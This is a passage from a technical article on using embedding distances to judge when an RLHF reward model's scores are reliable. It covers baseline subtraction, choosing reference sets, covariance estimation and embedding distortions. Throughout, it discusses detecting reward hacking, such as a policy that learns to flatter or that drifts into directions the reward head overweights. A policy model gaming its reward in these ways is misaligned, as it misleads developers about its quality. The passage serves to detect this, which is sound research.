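Subtracting an SFT response to the same prompt helps with the confidence width and corrects the other distances in the same way. Subtracting the average of several such baseline responses works better. Suppose that, in one direction, differences between prompts contribute a variance of 9 and differences between responses to the same prompt contribute a variance of 1. A response that is 3 units from the typical response to an average prompt is then only 3/√10 = 0.95 standard deviations from the overall mean. Subtracting one baseline response removes the prompt's contribution but adds the baseline's own variance, so the distance becomes 3/√2 = 2.1 standard deviations. Subtracting the average of four baselines increases it to 3/√1.25 = 2.7. The developer has to apply the same subtraction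 to the reference set, which requires baseline responses for its prompts too.

The baselines should come from a fixed model. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) assumes that responses to one prompt share its intent, while flaws such as verbosity or sycophancy vary between them and average out. That is plausible for an SFT model, but a policy that has learned to flatter will flatter in nearly every response. Some training algorithms already sample several responses per prompt from the policy. Using their average as the baseline would require no extra sampling, but it would subtract the flattery along with the intent.

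Zhang and colleagues tested a related correction in AdvPO, which subtracts the average embedding of reference responses from that of the policy's responses to the same prompts. The resulting policy beat one trained without the subtraction by 74% to 17% on TL;DR, and by 36.5% to 30.5% on Anthropic HH. They say the references keep the method from being too pessimistic. But the subtraction also pushes the policy towards the reference responses, which were better in TL;DR than in Anthropic HH, so the win rates don't isolate the benefit of removing the prompt's effect on the embedding.

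Subtracting a baseline prevents the score from detecting unfamiliar prompts. Even if the reward model wasn't trained on Swahili, a Swahili response may differ from its Swahili baseline in ordinary ways. It is better to keep two numbers, one for how far the baseline average is from the reference prompts' baselines and one for how unusual the response is given its prompt. The developer can compute the first number before training, and the policy can't change it.

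### What each reference set measures

The table compares four reference sets.

| Reference set | What a small distance suggests | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| All preference data | The reward model trained on similar responses | The labels there were wrong or uninformative |
| Preferred responses only | The response resembles good data | The score of an ordinary bad response is reliable |
| Held-out preference data | The response resembles the training data | The held-out set is too small or too narrow |
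| SFT responses | The policy has not moved far | SFT responses are themselves unlike the preference data |

The natural reference set for judging whether a score is reliable is all of the preference data, including the rejected responses, because the reward model learned from both sides of each pair. Dai and colleagues provide some evidence for defining familiarity by the reward model's training data, although they used token probabilities instead of embeddings. They trained a model to predict the next token in those data and called a response unsupported if it contained any token to which the model assigned no probability. They then paired responses from policy training with the initial model's responses to the same prompts. The proxy reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones, not far above the 50% expected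 from guessing. Unsupported responses may also have differed in other ways, since they became more common as training went on and longer responses have more chances to contain an unsupported token.

If the reference set contains only preferred responses, the distance partly measures quality. Suppose that, along the direction of the reward head, preferred responses average 1 and rejected ones −1, each with a standard deviation of 1. A typical rejected response is 2 standard deviations from the mean of the preferred responses, but only 0.7 from the mean of all the data, whose standard deviation is larger. The reward model has seen many such responses and can score them reliably, so a penalty based on preferred responses would lower rewards that are already correctly low. This matters less for a monitor that looks for bad outputs. Feng and colleagues used only safe conversations as their reference,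 and *LPDS* compares a model's response to a problem with its responses to variations it solved correctly.

An encoder that has fitted its training pairs closely may spread their embeddings differently from those of new responses, which would make even ordinary new responses look distant. Using held-out preference data as the reference set avoids this, but there are fewer held-out embeddings, and the confidence width can't use them because its matrix has to be built from the comparisons the head was trained on. A good compromise is to use the training data as the reference set and compare typical distances for training and held-out responses. If these distances differ a lot, the held-out data are the better reference for Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances.

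SFT responses are easy to generate and need no labels, and the developer can produce them for the same prompts that the policy will see. InfoRM, a reward model with a specially trained latent space, uses them to detect reward hacking. Distance from the SFT responses measures how far the policy has moved but, like the KL penalty, doesn't show whether it has moved towards or away from the preference data. If the preference data came from a stronger model than the SFT model, an improving policy may be flagged even though it has moved into a region where the reward model is more reliable.

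No published study appears to have compared these four reference sets on one reward model. Measuring a response's distance from both the preference data and the SFT responses would take little compute, and cases where it is close to one set but far from the other would be informative. A response far from the SFT responses but close to the preference data is probably less worrying than one far from both.

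### Keeping the reference set up to date

Retraining the reward model makes the stored embeddings obsolete, even if its scores barely change. Rotating the embeddings and the head's weights in the same way moves every embedding but leaves all scores identical, so old and new embeddings can't be compared. The developer needs to keep the original texts, embed them again, and recompute any thresholds. Re-embedding takes one forward pass per response, about a third of the compute of one pass of training over the same data. If only the head changes, the stored embeddings remain valid.

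If the encoder is frozen, the developer can easily include new labelled pairs in the confidence width by adding zz' to M for each new difference vector z. This changes the squared width for that difference from s to s/(1 + s), so a width of 1 falls to 0.71. The method works only without the label weights, because they change whenever the developer refits the head.

Adding the policy's own unlabelled responses to the reference set is a mistake. Suppose the set has 10,000 responses with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and the policy starts producing hacked responses at 6. If the developer adds 1,000 of them, the mean rises to 0.55 and the standard deviation to 1.97, so the hack's Mahalanobis distance falls from 6 to 2.8. Its nearest-neighbour distance falls to about zero for any k up to 1,000. The reward model's score for the hack is still just as wrong, because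 the model has not been trained on these responses.

A reference set made up of recent policy responses has this problem permanently, because a slowly drifting policy always stays close to its recent responses. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses such a moving reference, though not for embeddings. Its reward model outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each reward, and a response's uncertainty is the average overlap between its reward distribution and those of the latest policy responses. If all standard deviations are 1, a response with a mean reward of 3 has an overlap of 0.32 when recent mean rewards are around 0. The overlap rises to 1 when recent mean rewards reach 3, so the response's uncertainty triples although the reward model hasn't changed. Policies trained with this uncertainty as a penalty kept improving for longer than policies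 trained with an ordinary reward model, so a moving reference can be useful, but it doesn't measure the reward model's own uncertainty about a response.

Labels solve the problem only if the reward model is trained on them. Feng and colleagues could safely add Swahili conversations to their reference set because they knew the conversations were harmless and wanted only to stop false alarms. For a reward model, it is safer to add new responses to the reference set only after annotators have compared them and the model has been retrained on those comparisons.

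## Estimating the covariance from limited preference data

The Mahalanobis distance is reliable only if the estimate of the covariance matrix S is accurate. For an embedding of 4,096 numbers, S has about 8.4 million distinct entries, while a preference dataset may contain only tens of thousands of responses. Errors in S can make nearly every ordinary response look like an outlier, and some of the usual remedies hide real outliers.

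### Too few responses to invert the matrix

After their mean is subtracted, n embeddings vary in at most n − 1 directions. With 4,096 or fewer responses, S is therefore singular. The reference set has no variance in at least one direction, so computing D² would require dividing by zero. A pseudoinverse avoids this by ignoring such directions, but then an embedding can lie any distance from the mean along them without increasing D.

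Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much estimating the covariance from few examples hurts detection on text. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768-number embeddings, on five examples of each of 12 kinds of chatbot request, then used the distance to detect requests of other kinds. The AUROC was 0.850 with a covariance estimated from those 60 examples and 0.989 with one estimated from about 30,000. The fine-tuned model was the same in both cases, so its embeddings already contained the information needed for the higher score. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 examples, even though S is still singular at that point, presumably because these embeddings vary mainly in a few directions.

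### Ordinary responses that look like outliers

An estimated covariance matrix can be inaccurate even when it is invertible. Suppose embeddings have d = 1,000 coordinates and follow a normal distribution, and a developer estimates their mean μ and covariance S from n = 2,000 of them. With the true mean and covariance, D² would average 1,000, and 99% of responses would fall below the chi-squared threshold of about 1,107.

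For the 2,000 responses used in the fit, D² does average about 1,000. For fresh responses from the same distribution, it averages about 2,004, with a standard deviation of about 127. The threshold is seven standard deviations below that average, so it flags practically every ordinary fresh response. The general formula for the fresh average is

(1 + 1/n) · d · (n − 1) / (n − d − 2),

which follows from the exact distribution given by Li and Jin (2026), in *Data-Adaptive Subset-Size Selection for Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimation*. (It applies when S divides by n − 1 instead of n, which makes almost no difference here.)

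Checking the responses used in the fit won't reveal this problem, because their average D² is about d whatever the data look like. According to the formula in *Assessing and Visualizing Matrix Variate Normality* (2019), their distances follow a scaled beta distribution, which is narrower than the chi-squared. Only about three in 10,000 would exceed 1,107, so the threshold would look too lenient, if anything. None can exceed 1,998, which is less than the average D² of a fresh response, because a strange response in the fit also increases the variance in its own direction.

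Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, encountered this problem when looking for defects in photographs of products and materials. They set a chi-squared threshold that should have flagged 0.3% of normal images, but it flagged 99.8%. Adding many altered copies of the training images reduced the rate to 13.5% for a small network and 44.7% for a larger one. The larger network had the better AUROC (0.971 against 0.932). AUROC depends only on how the distances rank images, so a badly placed threshold does not affect it.

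*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* also uses a chi-squared threshold, in this case to flag policy responses that are unlikely at the 1% level given the SFT responses. Before fitting, it discards the SFT responses furthest from the mean to make the rest look more normally distributed. This makes the estimated variances smaller, so ordinary responses like the discarded ones may look like outliers. A rise in the share of flagged responses during training can still be informative, but a developer shouldn't assume the false alarm rate is 1%.

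### Why small variances come out too small

The eigenvalues of S are the estimated variances of the data along d perpendicular directions. Even if the true variance is 1 in every direction, these estimates spread out between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))², according to the Marchenko-Pastur theorem, a result about large random matrices. With 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples, they range from 0.086 to 2.91. *Stable Estimation of a Covariance Matrix Guided by Nuclear Norm Penalties* (2013) shows the same pattern in simulations, with the largest eigenvalues too high and the smallest too low.

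This happens because a 1,000-dimensional space has so many directions that, by chance, the samples vary very little in some of them. New responses have a variance of 1 in those directions, as in every other, so dividing by 0.086 makes their offsets count 12 times as much as they should. Offsets in the directions with overestimated variances count too little, but this doesn't compensate, because dividing by 2.91 instead of 1 removes only 0.66 from an average term of D², while dividing by 0.086 adds 10.7. Across all directions, the average term doubles.

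Raising the threshold stops the false alarms but doesn't restore the lost sensitivity. In this example, a real outlier's extra distance also doubles, but the standard deviation of D² among ordinary responses nearly triples, from 45 to 127. Measured in standard deviations, the outlier's extra distance is therefore about 30% smaller than it would be with the true covariance.

### How much data 4,096 dimensions need

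The table applies the formula to an embedding of 4,096 numbers, for which the 99% chi-squared threshold is about 4,310.

| Independent responses in the fit | Average D² of fresh responses | Ordinary fresh responses flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 22,705 | practically all |
| 8,192 | 8,196 | practically all |
| 20,000 | 5,152 | practically all |
| 50,000 | 4,462 | 93% |
| 200,000 | 4,182 | 9% |
| 400,000 | 4,138 | 3% |

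Even a hundred responses per dimension would leave three times as many false alarms as intended.

Preference data provide fewer independent responses than they contain, because both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. If embeddings are normally distributed and the prompt accounts for a share ρ of their variance in some direction, a pair carries as much information about that variance as 2/(1 + ρ²) independent responses. That is 1.6 responses when ρ is 0.5 and 1.1 when it is 0.9.

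The reward model in Xu, Lu and colleagues' router was trained on 6,766 pairs, or 13,532 responses, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers. If those responses were independent, the average D² of fresh responses would be 43% too large. If ρ were 0.9 in every direction, they would count as only about 7,500 independent responses, and the average would be more than twice the correct value. Subtracting the average embedding of four baseline responses to the same prompt would lower ρ from 0.9 to 0.2, and each pair would count as 1.9 independent responses.

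### Remedies and what they assume

Every remedy replaces missing data with an assumption about the covariance.

| Remedy | What replaces S | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge term | S + λI | Every direction has a variance of at least λ |
| Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage | A weighted average of S and a matrix with equal variances | One weight suits large and small variances |
| Diagonal covariance | The variances in S, without the correlations | Coordinates are uncorrelated |
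| Truncation | The k directions with the most variance | The other directions don't matter |
| Low rank plus diagonal | The same k directions, plus a simple noise term for the rest | Variation outside the k directions has no structure |
| Robust estimation | The covariance of the most typical responses | The other responses are contamination |

Adding a ridge term λ to every variance makes the covariance matrix invertible. This barely affects the score in a direction with a large variance, but in a direction that the data never covered, the variance becomes λ, so an offset of y adds y²/λ to D². For example, one response might have an offset of 6 in a direction with a variance of 4, and another an offset of 0.5 in an uncovered direction. With λ = 0.01, their D² values are 9.0 and 25, so the second response looks more unusual. With λ = 0.1, they are 8.8 and 2.5, so the first does.

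The same applies to the confidence width, which equals |y|/√λ for a response that lies entirely in an uncovered direction. λ therefore determines how heavily AdvPO penalizes anything absent from the preference data, although Zhang and colleagues describe it only as a regularizer for inverting the method's matrix. In the Bayesian derivation, 1/λ is the variance that the developer expects the reward head's weights to have before training, which gives some guidance on how large λ should be. Otherwise the confidence width avoids the estimation problem, because the matrix M records the comparisons the head learned from, whereas S estimates a population's covariance and can be wrong. A large width in a barely covered direction is therefore correct.

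**Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage** replaces the sample covariance S with (1 − α)S + αvI, where v is the average variance. A formula sets α to minimize the expected squared error in the covariance matrix, so the developer doesn't have to tune it. The method is still common. *MM++* (2026), for example, applies it at every layer of a network because the covariance there may not be invertible.

However, the largest variances dominate the squared error, while D² depends mostly on the smallest. Suppose that embeddings have 1,000 dimensions, with a variance of 100 in ten directions and 0.0001 in the other 990, and that the developer has 2,000 samples. The best α is then about 0.0055. Because the average variance is about 1, shrinkage adds about 0.0055 to every variance. This barely changes the large variances, but it is 55 times the true variance in the other directions. A response ten standard deviations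 out in one of those directions should add 100 to D², but it adds only 1.8. Rogue dimensions, which are coordinates with very large values, could produce this pattern in real embeddings.

Nonlinear shrinkage corrects each eigenvalue separately. *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012) recommends using it to estimate the inverse covariance directly instead of inverting a covariance estimate. Robinson and Latimer (2025), in *Spectrally Robust Covariance Shrinkage for Hotelling's T² in High Dimensions*, designed a version for testing a single new observation against a reference set, which is the task here. At a false alarm rate of one in 10,000, it detected up to 50% more anomalies than leading alternatives. Their theory requires more samples than dimensions. It also assumes that the new observation comes from a distribution with the same covariance as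 the reference set, which may not be true of a policy's responses.

**Diagonal covariance.** Keeping only the variance of each coordinate leaves 4,096 numbers to estimate instead of 8.4 million, and 200 independent responses are enough to estimate each one to within about 10%. But the distance then can't detect unusual combinations of coordinate values. If two coordinates each have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.99, a response at (2, −2) has a D² of 800 with the full covariance but only 8 with the diagonal one.

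Talur and colleagues compared the first three of these approaches with the plain sample covariance. The table shows the AUROC for spotting unfamiliar requests after training on five examples per category. The fixed shrinkage used α = 0.1.

| Dataset | Examples | Sample covariance | Diagonal | Fixed shrinkage | Ledoit-Wolf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, 3 categories | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
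| SNIPS | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.902 |
| ROSTD, 12 categories | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.944 | 0.943 |
| CLINC150 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.948 |

With very few examples, any of the remedies was far better than none, and the choice among them made little difference. Correlations mattered much more on Rippel and colleagues' images, where the diagonal distance had an AUROC of 0.851 and the full distance, with Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage, had one of 0.967. But *Data Invariants to Understand Unsupervised Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) found that shrinkage had little effect on a similar image detector.

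### What truncation throws away

Truncation to principal components keeps the k directions in which the reference set varies most. This removes the small eigenvalues that cause most of the noise, but a policy can drift in the removed directions. Suppose the reference embeddings have a standard deviation of 0.02 in some direction and the reward head's weight on it is 20, so this direction typically changes scores by 0.4 points in the preference data. If the policy finds responses with an offset of 0.2, it gains four points, and those responses are ten standard deviations from the mean in that direction. But truncation would probably remove a direction with a variance of only 0.0004, and then the offset wouldn't change the distance at all.

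Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, tested how much the low-variance directions matter in an image classifier with 512-dimensional embeddings. The nine directions with the most variance explained about 70% of it and were enough to match the network's full accuracy of 94.1%, while the other 503 gave only 20.5%. But those 503 were better at detecting pictures of house numbers as outliers, with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.881 for the nine and 0.939 for all 512. Rippel and colleagues found the same on their product images. Removing the directions that held the last 1% of the variance lowered the AUROC from 0.967 to 0.934, while keeping only those directions gave 0.961.

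Other results favour truncation. *Probabilistic Modeling of Deep Features for Out-of-Distribution and Adversarial Detection* (2019) reports better detection after removing up to 90% of the dimensions while keeping 99.5% of the information. The smaller space also allowed a separate covariance to be fitted to each category, which may explain the gain. The full distance understates how unusual an outlier is when it differs mainly in high-variance directions, like the similar photographs in Ren, Fort and colleagues' test, because it divides by the large variances in those directions. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) notes that Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage can only partly correct this.

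A policy can exploit any direction the reward head gives weight to, so a reward model's developer can't know which kind of outlier to expect. Truncation is especially bad for the confidence width because it drops the directions with the smallest eigenvalues in M, where the head's weights are most uncertain.

A low-rank-plus-diagonal model keeps the k main directions without ignoring the rest. In its simplest form, it gives all the remaining directions one common variance σ², so that

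D² = Σ yᵢ²/λᵢ + r²/σ²,

where yᵢ and λᵢ are the offset and variance in the i-th main direction, and r is the length of whatever part of the embedding's offset lies outside them. If σ is 0.05, the drift of 0.2 in the example adds 16 to D². That is less than the correct 100, but truncation would have added nothing. *Optimal Recovery of Precision Matrix for Mahalanobis Distance* (2019) derives the best correction of the eigenvalues under a similar assumption, a few strong directions plus noise. The developer can also report the two terms separately, which prevents ordinary variation in the main directions from hiding a drift outside them.

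### Should strange reference responses count?

Robust estimation deals with bad data, whereas the remedies so far deal with too little data. The minimum covariance determinant method looks for the h responses, out of n, whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant, which roughly means they occupy the smallest volume. It then estimates μ and S from those h responses alone.

The estimate depends on h, the number of responses kept. Li and Jin tested an existing method that kept 75% of a simulated dataset in which 30% of the points were outliers, so it had to include some of them. The error in the estimated mean was about 40 times larger when the outliers were concentrated at one point than when they were scattered. Li and Jin's own method, which chooses h from the data, kept about 70%. The method also needs h to exceed the number of dimensions. With fewer responses, a developer would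 have to combine it with shrinkage, as the estimators in *Large Dimensional Analysis and Optimization of Robust Shrinkage Covariance Matrix Estimators* (2014) do.

Robust estimation is useful when the reference set may contain a few hacked responses, because it stops them from inflating the variance and hiding later hacks. But it would probably also discard harmless but rare responses, such as the 20 Swahili conversations that Feng and colleagues added to their reference set to stop false alarms. The reward model learned from all of its preference data, including the rare responses, so it seems better to keep those responses unless the developer has a reason to distrust their labels.

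### Setting the threshold on held-out data

None of these remedies makes the chi-squared threshold trustworthy, so the developer should measure the false alarm rate instead of deriving it:

1. Split the preference data by prompt, so that all the responses to a prompt are in the same part. If possible, the second part should contain only pairs that the reward model didn't train on.
2. Estimate μ and the covariance from the first part, with a ridge term or shrinkage. To choose λ, set aside a slice of this part and pick the value under which the fitted normal distribution gives that slice the highest probability.
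3. Compute D for every response in the second part, and use the 99th percentile as the threshold.
4. Repeat step 3 after any change to μ, the covariance or λ.

In the example with 1,000 coordinates and 2,000 samples, fitting on 1,600 and holding out 400 would give a threshold for D² of roughly 3,160 without shrinkage, nearly three times the chi-squared value. But 400 responses are too few to estimate the 99th percentile well, because only four of them lie above it. With 1,000 independent held-out responses, the actual false alarm rate will usually be between 0.5% and 1.7%, and with 10,000, between 0.8% and 1.2%. The same procedure works for the confidence width, with M built from the pairs the head trained on.

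Held-out preference data can't show whether λ is right for the directions that matter most during policy training, because ordinary responses barely vary in those directions. Very different values of λ can produce the same false alarm rate but flag different responses from a policy that drifts in those directions. The developer can check this by scoring responses from an optimized policy with λ ten times smaller and ten times larger, resetting the threshold each time. If the set of flagged responses changes a lot, the flags depend more on λ than on the data.

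## Correcting for distorted geometry in transformer embeddings

A distance score can be unreliable even with plenty of data, because training a reward model doesn't make the raw distances between its embeddings meaningful. The embeddings usually share a large common component, and a few coordinates can have far larger values than the rest. In high-dimensional spaces, some points are also neighbours of very many others. Each distortion harms only some scores.

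### A component that all embeddings share

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. For random directions in a high-dimensional space, it is near 0. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) found that the vectors of all words lay in a narrow cone in almost every layer of three early language models, BERT, ELMo and GPT-2. Researchers call this anisotropy and usually measure it as the average cosine similarity of random pairs of vectors. In *All Bark and No Bite* (2021), Timkey and van Schijndel found an average of 0.885 in the last layer of GPT-2.

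One large coordinate shared by all embeddings can push their cosine similarities close to 1. Two vectors with 1,000 independent coordinates, each with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, have squared lengths of about 1,000 and a dot product close to 0, so their cosine is about 0, give or take 0.03. Adding one coordinate that equals 100 in both vectors raises the dot product to about 10,000 and the squared lengths to about 11,000, so the cosine becomes 0.91. For a related pair, the same change raises the cosine from 0.5 to 0.95. The related pair still has the higher cosine, but values that ranged from 0 to 1 now range only from 0.91 to 1.

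The Euclidean distance between the two vectors is still about 45, because the added coordinate cancels. It also cancels in the Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the mean. But it greatly increases the confidence width of a single response. Comparisons provide no information about the weight on a shared component, so with λ = 1 the coordinate adds 100² = 10,000 to every squared width. Two responses that would otherwise have widths of 1 and 2 get 100.005 and 100.02, and a penalty on the width would hardly distinguish them. Subtracting the embedding of a reference response to the same prompt removes the problem.

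Researchers disagree about why anisotropy occurs. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) lists several explanations based on how models learn to predict tokens when some are far rarer than others. In *Is Anisotropy Inherent to Transformers?*, Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2023) found anisotropy in models whose training should not have this effect, including models for data other than text. They suggest that the architecture may be responsible.

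They also disagree about its shape. *Extracting Sentence Embeddings from Pretrained Transformer Models* (2024), a review, describes researchers' argument that embeddings shift together in one direction rather than forming a cone, and that they spread out fairly evenly within local clusters. This would help distance scores, since subtracting the mean removes a common shift. The size of the effect also varies widely between models. *Kronecker Embeddings* (2026) measured anisotropy in six recent large models, using the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer, and found about 60 times as much in GPT-OSS-120B as in the next-highest model.

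Embeddings can be anisotropic and still work well. The same review cites a case in which fine-tuning increased anisotropy but made the model better at judging whether sentences had similar meanings. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) questions whether forcing embeddings to spread out evenly is useful. A developer therefore has a reason to correct for anisotropy when the distance score depends on it, but not to retrain the encoder.

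### Coordinates with extreme values

Timkey and van Schijndel traced most of the anisotropy they measured to between one and five coordinates, which they call rogue dimensions. In the last layer of XLNet, another early language model, one coordinate averaged 180, while the others averaged about −0.08 with a standard deviation of 0.77.

They tested how much these coordinates matter by removing them and checking whether the same pairs of words still looked similar. After they removed one coordinate from XLNet's last layer, the new cosine similarities explained only 3% of the variance in the old ones. In GPT-2's last layer, the figure was 82% after removing one coordinate and 23% after removing three. For Word2Vec, an older method that gives each word a single fixed vector, it was 99.8% after removing one. The rogue coordinates therefore vary a lot between words as well as having large averages,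 so subtracting the mean isn't enough to correct for them. They reached similar conclusions for Euclidean distance, and also found that the coordinates that dominated similarity did not dominate the models' predictions.

A developer using Euclidean distance can find rogue dimensions by sorting the coordinates by variance, because a coordinate's share of the average squared distance equals its share of the total variance. If the added coordinate in the example averaged 100 with a standard deviation of 50, it would contribute 5,000 to the average squared distance, while the other 1,000 coordinates together would contribute 2,000. A response's nearest neighbours would then mostly be responses with a similar value in that coordinate.

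Some extreme values occur only at particular tokens. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found individual values up to 100,000 times larger than others. In LLaMA2-7B, they appear in two fixed coordinates, at the starting token and at the first period or line break, and stay nearly constant whatever the text. *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that one coordinate of one layer's input controls whether a token develops them. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that in Qwen3-4B they then persist almost unchanged through the following layers.

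The size of outlier activations depends on the model. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) reports values of around 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but at most 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. Where the values are large, one or two directions can account for 50 to 90% of the variance in the middle layers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) cites a 1.4-billion-parameter model whose developers avoided the usual outliers by choosing a different optimizer.

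Massive activations mainly distort scores that average over tokens. Suppose the first token has a value of 8,000 in some coordinate of a middle layer, and the other tokens have values near 0. The average is about 80 for a text of 100 tokens and 16 for one of 500, so the average in this coordinate mostly measures text length. The final-token embedding from the last layer largely avoids this problem. *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, 2025) found no massive activations in the last layers of eight language models.

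They did find milder outliers there. They fed each model 50,000 Wikipedia passages and looked for coordinates whose typical value was among the most extreme 1% of all values. Each model had 4 to 38 such coordinates, out of 3,584 to 5,120. In most models, these coordinates make common words such as "the" more likely as the next token. Setting them to zero reduced next-word accuracy from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama-3-8B, but only from 48.4% to 48.0% in a Gemma model.

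A reward model doesn't need to predict common words, because its reward head replaces the layer that predicts tokens. But it starts from a language model and probably inherits these coordinates. There seem to be no published measurements of how many remain after preference training.

### Points that are neighbours of everything

In high-dimensional spaces, distances tend to be nearly equal. *Prediction Hubs are Context-Informed Frequent Tokens in LLMs* (Nielsen, Macocco and Baroni, 2025) illustrates this with 10,000 distances between random points with 300 independent coordinates of variance 1. Most distances are around 25, and none are below 20. A point slightly closer to the centre than usual is also slightly closer to the other points on average. If its squared distance from the centre is 250 instead of the typical 300, its average squared distance to the other points is 550 instead of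 600. Because distances are otherwise so similar, this small difference can put it among the nearest neighbours of very many points, which makes it a hub.

To detect hubs, a developer can use a measure that Radovanović and colleagues introduced in 2010, which counts how often each reference embedding appears among the k nearest neighbours of the others. The average count is always k, but with hubs the counts are very skewed, with a few huge values and many zeros. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) shows that this skew grows with the number of dimensions and isn't specific to one data distribution. The skew is also common in real embeddings. *GICDM* (2026) tested image encoders, and in the least affected case the top 1% of images appeared more than four times as often as average, while 10% never appeared.

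Nielsen and colleagues looked for hubs in five language models, using the last layer's final-token embeddings of 50,000 text fragments. They called a fragment a hub if it was among the ten nearest neighbours of at least 100 others. The table shows their results for fragments from a varied collection of texts, before and after they divided each embedding by its length.

| Model | Hubs | Largest count | Hubs, normalized | Largest count, normalized |
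|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 404 | 887 | 156 | 455 |
| Mistral | 292 | 2,723 | 201 | 596 |
| OPT | 181 | 700 | 180 | 707 |
| Llama 3 | 85 | 279 | 34 | 164 |
| OLMo | 41 | 220 | 41 | 220 |

The hubs were mostly unrelated in meaning to the fragments they were close to. Normalizing embedding lengths helped in three models and had no effect in the other two, presumably because their lengths were already nearly equal. The fragments were only 20 words long and often began or ended mid-sentence, so complete responses may behave differently.

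Hubs make nearest-neighbour distance a less reliable outlier score, especially in the empty regions between clusters. When all distances are nearly equal, the distance to the k-th neighbour depends mostly on how far the response is from the overall mean. An unusual response near the mean then gets a low outlier score, even though its closest neighbours may be unrelated hubs.

### Which scores depend on scale

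The Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance corrects for rogue dimensions automatically. Suppose we rescale the coordinates, or more generally multiply every embedding by an invertible matrix A. The offset e − μ becomes A(e − μ) and the covariance S becomes ASA', so the squared distance becomes

(e − μ)'A'(ASA')⁻¹A(e − μ) = (e − μ)'S⁻¹(e − μ),

which is what it was before. A coordinate with a variance of 2,500 therefore counts no more than any other.

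A ridge term breaks this invariance because it adds the same λ to every variance. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, an offset of three standard deviations in a coordinate with standard deviation s contributes 9s²/(s² + λ) to D². With λ = 1, that is 9.0 for s = 50, 4.5 for s = 1 and 0.09 for s = 0.1. The λ in the confidence width has a similar effect. The table shows how each distortion affects each score, assuming an accurate covariance estimate.

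| Score | Shared component | Rogue dimensions | Hubs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity to neighbours | Compresses the range | Dominate | Harmful |
| Euclidean distance to neighbours | No effect | Dominate if they vary | Harmful |
| Mahalanobis, full covariance | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Mahalanobis with a ridge term | No effect | Other coordinates can count too little | No effect |
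| Confidence width of one response | Adds a large constant | Other coordinates can count too little | No effect |

### Centring, standardizing and whitening

Centring subtracts the reference mean from every embedding. It takes almost no computation and restores the cosine in the first example to about 0, but it doesn't help with coordinates that vary too much. *Kronecker Embeddings* describes a stronger method from 2018 that also removes the few directions with the most variance. This improved older word embeddings, but it is risky for a reward model because those directions may encode the preference. In Feng and colleagues' guard model, for example, ordinary conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe, and removing that direction would hide outliers along it.

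Standardizing also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel found that this brought cosine similarity closer to human judgements of how similar words are. Standardizing, like estimating a diagonal covariance, needs only a few hundred responses. A developer should standardize the embeddings before adding a ridge term or applying Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage to a Mahalanobis distance, so that λ has the same effect on every coordinate.

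Standardizing is harder to justify for the confidence width, where λ represents how large the reward head's weights could plausibly be. Standardizing changes that assumption by allowing much larger weights on coordinates that barely vary. This makes the width more sensitive to a policy that exploits those coordinates, but also more likely to raise false alarms.

Standardizing can also amplify rounding errors. Language models often use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Between 128 and 256, it can represent only whole numbers, so if a coordinate averages 180 and varies by less than 1, most of its apparent variation is rounding. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that some activations in Gemma-3 were too large for float16, another 16-bit format, and became infinities. Running the reward model at 32-bit precision avoids both problems but takes more memory and time.

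Standardized coordinates can still be correlated. If 100 coordinates all encode the same feature, that feature counts 100 times in a Euclidean distance. Whitening corrects this by multiplying the centred embedding by S^(−1/2), where S is the covariance matrix. The Euclidean distance from the mean then equals the Mahalanobis distance. Whitening requires the full covariance matrix, and inverting it amplifies the noise in its estimate.

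Whitening could also make hubs worse. Embeddings that vary mainly in a few directions behave like points in a low-dimensional space, where hubs are rare. Whitening gives all 4,096 directions equal variance, which is when distances concentrate most. For nearest-neighbour distances, it therefore seems safer to standardize first and whiten only if a held-out test shows an improvement.

### Dividing by the length

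In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) divide every embedding by its length before computing the mean, the covariance and the Mahalanobis distance. They tested 44 image classifiers on five sets of outliers, with thresholds that accepted 95% of ordinary images. Normalizing the embeddings reduced the average share of outliers missed from 42.5% to 34.9%, and it improved the results for 41 of the 44 models.

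Normalization helped because longer embeddings tended to get larger distances, whether or not the image was an outlier. In one model, many outliers had short embeddings, so their distances were too small to flag them. For one set of outliers, normalization reduced the share missed with this model from 58.2% to 31.3%. On 17 tests with synthetic images such as plain colours and noise, the unnormalized distance failed between 5 and 14, depending on the model, and the normalized distance failed none.

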